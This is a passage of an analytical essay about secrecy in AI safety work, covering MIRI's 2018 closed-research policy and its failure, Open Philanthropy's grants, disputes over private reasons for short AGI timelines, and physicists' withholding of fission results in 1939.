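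This argument is in some tension with the fear of capability gains. If MIRI's ideas were too rough to help its allies, they were probably too rough to help anyone build AGI. Soares could answer that rough ideas become useful later, and that publication cannot be undone. But in that case secrecy was attractive in 2018 largely because MIRI thought it would lose little by it. Soares gave a similar explanation of the timing, saying that MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier because of its drawbacks, but now cared less about outreach and was less short of money.

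### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and it would lose the chance to speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they came. It would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social friction. Soares was not very worried about slowing down others, and MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, but he thought it would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full.

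On LessWrong, a student planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Another commenter said that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field, and that bright newcomers learned to think along the right lines by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI post rough scraps once it was confident they were safe.

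The loss of outside feedback matters most in judging how far to trust insiders. Because MIRI's method was unpublished, only people at MIRI could find flaws in it, and Soares had described a group that selected its members partly for shared research taste.

### How outsiders judged work they could not see

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented the policy as a departure from computer science's tradition of openness and reported that MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data about its consequences.

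As an early consequence, MIRI stopped making public forecasts about its own output. Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. In its review of that year, MIRI published his scores for the work it had released. Decision theory scored 2 against a predicted 3, the study of how a system can model a world that contains it scored 1 against 3, and work on how to delegate safely to another system scored 1 against 2. The other two areas scored 2, as predicted.

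MIRI said that these scores did not reflect its overall progress, because it had kept more of the research private than Garrabrant expected when he made the forecasts. That may well be true, but it also means that the public scores could not count against the research as a whole. MIRI registered no predictions for the following year, saying it could not foresee what it would disclose. It reported "steady and significant" progress on the new directions, for which outsiders had no scores, and said this was in line with its high expectations, though much slower than it would have liked.

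Outsiders could look for an independent opinion from MIRI's main institutional funder, Open Philanthropy, which distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI's research closely in 2016, two years before the secrecy policy, and found it hard to judge even then.

MIRI chose five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, including Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two advisors reviewed each of the first four papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. With one exception, the reviewers found the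 work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors estimated that the total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Open Philanthropy was somewhat cautious about that last judgement and about its wider one on the agenda's relevance. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic of the advisors, which might mean that he understood something the others did not. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviewers' verdict was weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. But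 the same prediction could be used to explain away any poor review, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to assess MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. Its reasons for the smaller grant included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the possibility that Open Philanthropy's own assessment was wrong.

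The remaining item that MIRI submitted was logical induction, which it had not yet written up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential, so outside academics did not review it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews for their colleagues. They thus acted as cleared reviewers, trusted people who see withheld material and report on it. MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said that, even with these reviews, it would remain substantially uncertain until it could study a written version.

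MIRI then published its work on logical induction, which qualified researchers outside MIRI could read. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety reviewed the work very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. Largely because of this review, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its advisors' views still left it sceptical of the research on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being very valuable.

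Once the new policy was in force, the grants grew further and the explanations became shorter.

| Award | Amount of general support | Period | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | Detailed review, with strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | Very positive outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019, raised that November | $2,652,500 | two years | Combined judgement of a committee |
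| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | Combined judgement of a committee |

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors who knew the organisations concerned. MIRI (2019) reported that Open Philanthropy averaged their votes to set the size of each grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) does not evaluate the undisclosed research. It refers readers to the pros and cons in earlier write-ups, all of which predate the policy. Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant in the same way. Some committee members may have known a good deal about the secret work, but readers can't tell from these explanations whether they did.

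The four grants come to about $14.6 million, and Open Philanthropy made about $10.4 million of that available after MIRI had announced that it would publish little. MIRI (2020) called the last grant its largest to date and expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. So MIRI did not suffer the loss of funding that Soares had feared, at least from this source. Open Philanthropy never claimed that the rising sums reflected a favourable review of the secret research, though an outsider might have read them that way. It had earlier justified its support partly by MIRI's past contributions and by the value of having unusual approaches in the field, and neither reason requires confidence in a particular unpublished project.

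### The outcome

In December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress on the new directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The update came 25 months after the prediction that the research would not die soon.

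Soares said part of the explanation was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment would be. He did not know why it had failed, and named three possibilities: the team had carried it out badly, the subject was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation was scaling back the work and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

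In 2018 MIRI said that its approach had a shot and that some of its staff were hopeful. A project with a one-in-five chance will usually fail, so it would be unfair to call the announcement a false promise. Even the prediction that the research would not die soon is not plainly false if a few people carried on. But that prediction was the most definite thing MIRI said about the programme's future, and everyone there apparently agreed with it. Two years later the leadership had given up on the programme as its main hope. The staff could see everything that the public could not, and they were misled by how the research felt from the inside, with new ideas appearing and connecting. That feeling was the main evidence that Soares had offered outsiders.

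The weight of an unseen argument depends on how often people in this position are wrong. This episode gives a listener some evidence about that, but one case is too little to derive a rate from, and early-stage research often fails, whether it is public or private. The colleagues' unanimity adds little evidence, since they did not reach their views separately. In MIRI's favour, it announced the failure plainly when no outsider could have exposed it, which makes its reports of hope more believable.

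The outcome does not show that the 2016 reviewers were right either. They had assessed the earlier Agent Foundations agenda, and nobody outside MIRI has published a review of the work that replaced it as the main focus. At most, their doubt that Agent Foundations would help if AGI came soon through deep learning overlaps with Soares's later complaint that the newer work was too slow for the time remaining.

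None of this counts much against MIRI's belief that AGI is dangerous. MIRI was trying to solve the alignment problem, and it would probably fail if the problem is as hard as it says. Anyone who had given the programme a fair chance of success should now think catastrophe slightly more likely. Soares reported that MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own approach without becoming any less pessimistic about other people's.

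Yet the same people made both judgements, and a critic may fairly ask whether the intuition that overrated the research also overrates the risk. Unlike the research, MIRI published much of its argument about risk, so readers can test that part for themselves. For the part MIRI has not stated, the research programme is relevant evidence of how well its researchers judge questions too abstract for experiments to correct their mistakes quickly.

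### What became of the withheld work

MIRI does not appear to have published the technical content of the programme since. *2020 Updates and Strategy* does not describe what the team tried, and MIRI added that its other research was also mostly private and that its published work was generally unrepresentative of the whole. So other researchers cannot investigate the cause of the failure, which Soares himself could not identify. If the theory was flawed, describing the flaw would probably be safe and might save someone else years of work. If the theory was sound and the team carried it out badly, the original fear about capability gains might still apply. Because MIRI did not know which was true, it had a reason to stay silent even about a failure.

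MIRI did eventually release some other internal material, including an almost unedited strategy document that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017. Staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never found the time to revise it to their satisfaction. They explained that their own research was no longer going well, so they were less sure of the best path and saw more value in open discussion. They did not cite danger as a reason for the delay.

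By then MIRI was moving from research towards public argument. At the end of 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, mainly to pay for communication and policy work. A commenter in the online discussion asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the previous several years. The commenter suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report each one's cost, hours worked, general type and whether it was still running.

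A MIRI employee, speaking partly for the organisation but mostly for themselves, replied that people overestimated how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said this fear had led to the closed-by-default policy but was not why MIRI published no complete list of outputs and spending. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, the employee said, and donors who preferred to fund a specific known product should give it less. On this account, not every gap in MIRI's public record reflects an information hazard. Former staff have separately disputed whether MIRI had any secret insight into building AGI.

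When asked which projects had failed, the employee mentioned a research push in 2020 and 2021, apparently the last phase of the same programme or its immediate successor. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet", an ambitious attempt at a speculative idea, but said it had produced essentially nothing. The employee also said that MIRI staff seemed fairly well calibrated in their private estimates of a project's chances of success. MIRI could let outsiders check this without describing any project, by recording each estimate when staff make it and later publishing the whole list with the outcomes. Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 came close to such a record, but they covered only Agent Foundations, and MIRI discontinued them after a year in which none of the published work did better than forecast.

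## Private reasons for expecting general AI soon

MIRI's leaders eventually told outsiders how their private research had turned out, but people with private reasons for expecting AGI soon have seldom given a similar account. Their beliefs still affect which projects other people start and what risks those people are willing to take. In this field, a person's "timelines" are their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Someone with short timelines who says that explaining them would bring AGI closer is asking others to hurry for reasons they cannot examine.

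### What people have declined to explain

Some of the evidence that people withhold such reasons comes from other people's memories. A contributor to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion about Open Philanthropy, recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisors on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was very risky. The account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot confirm it because the contributor named nobody.

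If the account is accurate, the hosts were hiding the belief itself, because the attention it attracted might do harm. They need not have had any technical secret, though an outsider who heard a rumour of the talk might easily have assumed they did.

In 2019, a MIRI employee who writes on LessWrong as Vaniver defended secrecy in a personal capacity. Vaniver gave the hypothetical example of someone who expects AGI soon because two technologies, X and Y, might fit together neatly. Vaniver argued that announcing this would make AGI more likely to come soon "because someone plugs together technology X and technology Y", but did not claim to know of such a pair.

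Soares's public comments on timelines are more revealing, because he gave most of his reasons and then ran out of things to say. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he responded to a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Soares put the chance of AGI within about half a century above 80% and listed six considerations:

- AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go.
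- Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs, and computers could now do nearly all of those things.
- Anecdotes about the Wright brothers and the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to him that the world looks much as it did in 2021 when a technology is close.
- He would not be very surprised to learn that some group was already on the brink.
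- A well-known estimate based on computing power seemed to him conservative.
- When he adjusted his expectations until good and bad surprises about AI were equally common, he ended up expecting a lot of progress.

Anyone can examine these considerations, but they don't explain why the remaining distance should be short. On that point, Soares wrote, "The gap between us and AGI is made mostly of intangibles." In his model, good programming and good theorem proving were already very close to full AGI, and he thought people could no longer name any other barriers.

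Carlsmith saw a huge number of tasks that people could do and AI could not. He thought Soares must be assuming that AI would take over human mental work nearly all at once, and asked for the basis of that assumption. He also doubted that the lack of named obstacles meant much. Engineers can list the obstacles to a very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the basic physics, but AI researchers lacked that kind of understanding and might not recognise an obstacle. Neuroscience had made good progress for more than 50 years and might still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain.

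According to Rob Bensinger's summary of his answer, Soares said that before 2014 people at AI conferences liked to declare that AGI was far off because AI could not do some particular thing, and that later they avoided committing themselves. This is evidence about the mood of researchers, who may have lost confidence because AGI was near or because some of their earlier predictions had failed. Soares had conceded that the world might look much the same when a technology is "a little far" away as when it is near.

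He summed up his position on timelines as "wanna bet?" and said he didn't know what else would get to the root of the disagreement without hearing more about where he and Carlsmith differed. He did not say that an answer would be dangerous. This looks more like an intuition he couldn't put into words than reasoning he was withholding.

One advantage of betting is that people can lose money on a bad intuition without ever putting it into words. But Soares's estimate ran to about 2070, so a bet on it could take decades to settle, and Carlsmith, though open to betting, wanted to work out his own view first. Even a shorter bet may give a believer no reason to accept. In 2026, when someone online put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%, a sceptic offered them a bet that would pay $3,000 if AGI arrived and cost $1,000 if it did not. At 25%, the expected gain is zero (a quarter of $3,000 less three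 quarters of $1,000), so a person who honestly believed the figure would have no reason to accept. Someone who expects AGI to end in catastrophe also expects to have little use for the winnings.

Soares did offer one possible test. According to Bensinger's summary, he was willing to say that certain kinds of theorem proving would come "just before the end". AI systems now write proofs, so the test depends on which kinds he meant, but the published comments do not specify them.

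People can describe some of what current AI lacks without giving a recipe for building AGI. After companies released models that reason at length before answering, one commenter wrote that the results showed this kind of training could produce superhuman performance on some tasks with short horizons, answers that a computer can check with little compute, and a need for at most shallow new concepts. The commenter was much less sure that the method would extend to all of science and engineering. Readers can compare this description with each new model even if they don't know the theory behind the description.

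Conjecture, an AI alignment organisation, published its internal policy for handling information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, remarking that few writers had turned discussion of the problem into rules that people could follow. Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, were among those who gave feedback on the text. Their feedback does not commit them to the policy, much less show that they held secrets of their own.

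### The 2019 argument over secrecy

Vaniver's defence of secrecy was a reply to Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. In a 2019 essay, Taylor had called short timelines a scam, meaning that incentives in the technology industry and in AI research pushed people to exaggerate how close AGI was. She also criticised discussing AGI strategy in private so that others would not get the wrong ideas. She thought the fears behind this secrecy rested on scary stories and little evidence.

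Several commenters pointed out that people could have motives to argue for either short or long timelines. One said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the industry's incentives did not explain their views. Another replied that nonprofits and universities also gain when people believe a new technology is dangerous, because their advice becomes more valuable. A third said long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom feared that hype would damage the field's credibility and funding.

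Vaniver accepted that someone who keeps an idea private may never hear that others have already tried to join X and Y and found that it does not work. Vaniver thought private discussion was far better than none for catching such mistakes, and that public discussion might not be much better than private. Explaining the secrecy was also difficult, because a person who has five reasons for privacy but can easily state only three may leave listeners thinking they have heard them all.

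One respondent proposed a compromise in which researchers could publish their probability distribution for the arrival of AGI and say what percentage of their reasoning consisted of technical views they would not share. They would share the rest, which would consist of base rates and other general considerations. The respondent saw little downside to researchers telling people which types of reasoning they found most persuasive.

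Publishing two estimates, one with the private reasons and one without, would be more useful than publishing one. Suppose a researcher thinks that public evidence alone makes AGI within 15 years 20% likely, and that the private reasons raise this to 50%. The odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the researcher is treating the private reasons as evidence with a likelihood ratio of four. A reader who shares the 20% estimate and thinks such reasons prove sound about half the time might settle near 35%, midway between the two. A reader given only the 50% estimate could not tell how much of it depended on trusting the private reasons.

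The same reply listed the harms of keeping these arguments private. Safety researchers were more likely to be wrong, because nobody had tested their reasoning in public, and so they might choose less relevant projects. People wasted effort trying to reconstruct one another's arguments and decide whom to trust. The field had less common knowledge to coordinate with and less credibility with other AI researchers. The writer added that the more likely a private argument is to be wrong, the less harm publishing it can do. Since predictions about AI usually fail, the writer reasoned, most private arguments about timelines should be fairly safe to publish. Vaniver mostly agreed and singled out this last point.

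Publishing a private argument can be dangerous even if most such arguments are wrong. If one in 50 is correct and would let someone build AGI years earlier, publishing all 50 may do a great deal of harm. A person deciding whether to publish has to multiply the chance that their argument is correct by the damage that publishing it would do if it were.

Taylor thought that people often have good reason to keep technical details secret, but that they should openly discuss strategy, such as what to expect from AI and how to respond. In her view, people who do stupid things with AI usually do them because they have bad beliefs about strategy, and rivals who do not know one another's plans may frighten each other into a race. She allowed that someone might one day make a good public argument for keeping some strategic topics secret.

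Vaniver answered that strategy implies details, and gave the Space Shuttle as an example. The United States said the Shuttle would save money, which was plainly untrue. As Vaniver told the story, the Soviets trusted the Americans to be rational, inferred that the Shuttle had a secret use, and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been a secret use, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. The story supports Vaniver's point that a visible decision can reveal a hidden reason. It also counts against trusting hidden reasons, because there was no secret use and the Soviets had wrongly assumed that a puzzling decision must have a good explanation.

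Another commenter, unconnected with MIRI, objected that Taylor's approach would punish honest people. The commenter imagined a researcher, Alice, who believes a topic is dangerous for reasons that only someone who understands the topic can follow. Alice can share neither the topic nor her reasons for silence. If outsiders then assume she is lying or rationalising, she must either release something harmful or suffer for behaving well. She might also steer her research away from anything she would later have to explain.

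Taylor replied that people in Alice's position usually have other options, such as arguing in the abstract, citing historical cases or discussing a hypothetical situation. Alice can also share the information with Carol, whom both she and the doubter Bob trust, and Carol can tell Bob how dangerous it is. Taylor would not believe someone who refused all of this and claimed that even the general argument for secrecy was too dangerous to state, which she called "frankly absurd". She accepted that such a person might be right, but thought it very unlikely, and believed the loss of reputation fairly reflected that. She suspected cliquishness more often than deliberate selfishness.

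Taylor's argument is the stronger one when an intermediary is available. Bob can leave his beliefs mostly unchanged and decline to act on Alice's word without assuming that she is lying. The objection is stronger when there is no one like Carol. One participant doubted that the community had generally trusted arbiters, and noted that people often trust someone because of private information, such as having talked to Carol and found her sensible. The reply was that an arbiter needs the trust of only the two people concerned. That works for Alice and Bob, but it is much harder for a whole profession or a government, whose members do not all trust the same people.

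Secrecy also distorts the public argument. Taylor had written that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. A commenter on her essay asked readers to imagine one claiming that biological weapons are too hard to use to be worth defending against. An expert who knew otherwise would not rebut it by explaining how to use them. If people who think the danger is real keep quiet and people who doubt it do not, the published arguments will favor doubt more than the full set of arguments does. Readers should allow for this, but they cannot tell from the silence how many replies were withheld or whether any would have succeeded.

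### How a remark about AGI grew

Claims that nobody writes down can change as people repeat them. Taylor's 2021 *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up to an account of her time at and around MIRI, mentions among many other topics a conversation with Soares years earlier about whether the pieces needed to build AGI had already been published.

Soares replied that, as he recalled, Taylor had been arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he had answered that confidence in long timelines requires positive knowledge. He had then said in exasperation that, for all they knew, researchers had already published the missing insights and someone only had to work out how to put them together. Soares read Taylor's account as implying that he had claimed the missing insights were in the literature, and even that he had identified them himself, and he denied both.

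Taylor changed her text to make clear that he had not meant either. She explained that she had inferred the stronger claim from what he said, because working out a design for AGI would show that the pieces already existed only if the design would work when scaled up. She added that he had been talking about AI arriving within the next 20 years, which had made the stronger reading seem natural. Neither of them produced a recording or notes made at the time.

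The three versions deserve very different responses. Someone who says "for all we know, the pieces are published" claims only that no one can rule it out, which is almost no evidence that AGI is near. "The pieces are published" is a prediction, which a listener might judge by the speaker's record. Someone who says "I know which pieces they are" would be claiming to know one of the most consequential secrets in the world. A listener who heard the last version secondhand and trusted it as a serious researcher's claim would have revised their beliefs based on something Soares says he never claimed.

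Another participant in the 2021 discussion concluded that Taylor's summaries of other people were more likely than not to be misinterpretations, partly because she selected the remarks that had surprised her most. The participant advised her to write that someone had said things she "interpreted to mean X". The same selection affects any retelling, since people are more likely to repeat a startling remark about AGI than a dull one.

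Written records can help people check their memories. In January 2026, a commenter on MIRI's fundraising announcement added a warning to an earlier comment, asking readers to treat its recollections as unreliable. The commenter had found Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018, which showed that the commenter had misremembered important details. Taylor and Soares were recalling spoken remarks from a similar period and had no written record to check.

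People's AGI timelines are easy to misreport even when nobody is keeping a secret, because people plan for unlikely events. Vaniver gave the example that a 5% chance of Lyme disease can justify prompt treatment because delay is harmful. Someone who spends all their time preparing for AGI within ten years may think it will probably take longer, but that the possibility of early AGI needs attention first. Colleagues who see only the preparation may conclude that the person has private reasons for thinking AGI is imminent.

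### Paying for secrets without obeying them

In 2022 an online thread discussed the complaint that some researchers call their work too dangerous to share, so nobody can check it and to outsiders they appear to have done nothing. One participant agreed that this let people falsely claim private insights without being caught, but thought it would also be bad to circulate ideas that might be precursors to a world-ending machine. The participant proposed treating such people, whom the thread called "sorcerers", rather like tenured professors. Yudkowsky had shown insight into the alignment problem in his public writing, had said he intended to solve it, and had then more or less received this kind of support from donors.

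The participant added that nobody should trust the sorcerers' opinions or follow their instructions where those rested on unshared work. Funding a sorcerer carries a different risk from deferring to one, though admirers tend to conflate them because it seems odd to pay for someone's judgement and then ignore it. A donor who funds ten secret projects can be satisfied if one succeeds, and loses a known sum on the others, but someone who abandons a career or supports a law because a sorcerer recommends it needs that particular sorcerer to be right.

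A reply accepted the idea of tenure in this case and made the argument against deference more precise. Many people in AI say they have secrets important enough to produce AGI, and many of them have somewhat impressive achievements, but those achievements fall far short of justifying the belief that they know how to build it. Without further evidence, an outsider should put any particular researcher's chance of knowing how close to zero.

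Suppose 200 researchers claim to know enough to build AGI and one of them is right. A listener who knows nothing else should give each a 0.5% chance of being right. Now suppose one of the researchers has evidence, such as a brilliant publication, that is ten times as likely to come from someone who knows how to build AGI as from someone who doesn't. This strong evidence raises the odds from 1:199 to 10:199, or just under 5%, so the researcher is still very probably wrong.

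| Strength of evidence (likelihood ratio) | If 1 claimant in 200 is right | If 1 in 50 is right | If 1 in 10 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 17% | 53% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The low base rate suits the claim to know how to build AGI, because very few people could know this while AGI does not exist. Claiming a private reason to expect AGI within 15 years is more modest. Dozens of people could notice the same promising trend and all be right, so a higher base rate, from a column further to the right, may be fairer. How sceptical listeners should be therefore depends on which claim the speaker is making.

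The same reply suggested three ways to give outsiders evidence of a secret without revealing it. A researcher can demonstrate the capability, have a third party evaluate the idea without passing it on, or do public work that is impressive in the same way the secret is supposed to be.

A demonstration is the most persuasive kind of evidence, because it is hard to fake something that works. It can also be the most dangerous to share, since rivals who learn that something is possible know where to look. A system that performs one surprising task is good evidence of a new method but weaker evidence that the method leads to AGI.

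A third-party evaluator would play the role Taylor gives Carol. Third-party evaluation worked reasonably well for MIRI's logical induction, where the reviewers could judge a mathematical result. A reviewer of a private argument about timelines would have to decide whether an untested combination of technologies would succeed, and experts often disagree about that even when everything is public. The reviewer could still say whether the secret was a specific mechanism or a general feeling, which would help outsiders choose between the claims.

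Public work is the safest way to support a claim that rests on a secret, but the work has to resemble the secret closely. Yudkowsky's essays may show that he understands why alignment is difficult. They are much weaker evidence that he or anyone near him knows how engineers will build AGI, which takes a different skill. A researcher's published record of correct, specific predictions about which training methods would work would be much closer to the secret.

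### What disclosure would cost

The case for silence assumes that publishing speeds up dangerous work more than it helps people prepare. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research, argued against a related assumption in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether AI systems could do dangerous things. The team had just published some results on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out transcripts, details of the agents it had tested and a thorough account of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

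He mainly had in mind information about existing systems, such as test tasks, results and small improvements in the design of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a goal in steps. He argued that developers who underestimate their systems will take too few precautions, and that governments tend to respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

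He reasoned partly that faster progress now means somewhat slower progress later, because it uses up easy improvements that larger investments would otherwise exploit. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by a day, about half a day would be regained later, though he was open to any figure from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much to safety work as a day now. On those figures the loss and the gain cancel out, since half a day at double value is worth one day now. If only a fifth of a day were regained, the net loss would be 0.6 of a present day, so the conclusion is sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured.

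Christiano also doubted that ideas depend on particular people. Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. It did not spread widely at first, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. If combining X and Y is as obvious as chain of thought was, one observer's silence may delay it by only weeks.

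Critics of secrecy within the AI safety community similarly argue that talk of information hazards encourages a "great man" theory of science, in which one person's insight can decide the future. Very few individuals or small groups solve a scientific field alone. A contributor to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expected any sudden gains in AI to come from the largest organisations. The contributor thought the evidence so far counted against secrecy, but that abstract arguments could not settle the matter and circumstances might change quickly.

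Chain of thought is a favourable example, however. It is well known because people found it and it eventually worked. A useful idea that occurred to one person in 2019 and to nobody since would not appear in any history of independent discovery. The example shows that some important ideas are easy to find, but not how many are hard to find.

Christiano's argument does not apply directly to private reasons for short timelines, because a test result describes a system that its makers can already examine, whereas a new route to AGI might be unknown to every company. Disclosure would still have some of the same benefits. If someone has a strong reason to think AGI is a few years away, governments and safety researchers would gain a great deal from knowing it, and they can't act sensibly on a warning they have good grounds to discount.

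The hosts of the 2018 talk feared that such warnings would attract investment instead. Christiano would reply that by 2023 people eager to build AI were already pushing hard enough to meet diminishing returns, while governments were more sensitive to clear evidence and consensus. That is more convincing for 2023 than for 2018, when far less money was going into language models. Secrecy about timelines may have been reasonable when the hosts asked for it and then lost most of its purpose by 2023.

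Christiano was speaking only for himself and did not consider his post a complete or convincing argument. He aimed just to match the clarity of the case against sharing, which he said people had mostly not laid out explicitly. He had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, so he had a stake in its work, though he said he had supported the team because he already held these views. His estimates are as hard to check as many private ones, but he stated the steps between them, so a critic can dispute the half day or the doubling without guessing what he had in mind.

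### Why shorter timelines would not settle the matter

People still disagreed in 2026 about when AGI would arrive. One person gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, meaning AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A sceptic who had offered a bet replied that, if this happened, employment in those fields should be collapsing by the end of 2027, which anyone will be able to check.

About six years after the 2019 discussion, one participant admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The people who promoted AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it. This is a reason not to dismiss a conclusion because of who gains from it, and a reminder that people can reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons.

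Early AGI would be only modest evidence that anyone's private argument was sound, because public trends could also make it likely. Suppose AGI within 15 years would be 90% likely if a researcher's private reasons were good, and 60% likely, on public trends alone, if those reasons were worthless. Its arrival by then would be 1.5 times as likely if the reasons were good, so a listener who had given them a 20% chance of being sound would move to about 27%. If public trends alone made early AGI 85% likely, the listener would move only to about 21%.

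A forecast of when AGI will arrive can come true even if the argument behind it is false. For example, a researcher might expect AGI because X and Y fit together, and companies might instead reach it by training larger versions of existing models. Soares's 2021 considerations were nearly all public, so a reader who found them persuasive could have shortened their timelines without crediting him with any private insight. Testing the insight itself would require a description of the mechanism, written beforehand and kept where others could later open it, to compare with what the engineers did.

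Correctly predicting when AGI will arrive would be even weaker evidence that someone is right about catastrophe. They could be right that AGI was close and wrong that its abilities would outpace its alignment, because the two predictions rest on largely different reasons.

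## Physicists who hid fission results, 1939 to 1942

In 1939 and 1940, physicists in several countries withheld results that pointed towards an atomic bomb. Defenders of secrecy about AI, including some in the 2019 exchange over timelines, can cite this as a case where people kept back technical reasons for expecting a catastrophe and turned out to be right. Specialists examined the most important results in secret before governments acted on them, so the case also shows how people can check a claim without publishing it.

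The results concerned fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which researchers discovered in December 1938. If each split nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others, the process would sustain itself as a chain reaction and release enormous energy.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.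 Anyone who judged his warning by the secret patent alone would have had good reason to reject it, but the discovery of fission later made his general fear realistic.

In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi, who doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

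Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, and Fermi, who wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard, did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

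The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. In *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard recalled that when he saw the neutrons on 3 March, he knew the world was headed for trouble. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, then agreed to delay them while Szilard and his friends sought a wider pact. Under their plan, physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery, but journals would hold back printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build a fission bomb or keep the results secret, but he agreed to the plan.

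The French refused, cabling in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". A press report had misled them into thinking an American group had already announced the key result. They also expected private copies to leak, feared losing funds for nuclear power if rivals published first, and thought a bomb was many years away. That estimate was sensible for the bombs people then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Weart adds that the French might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it, instead of refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

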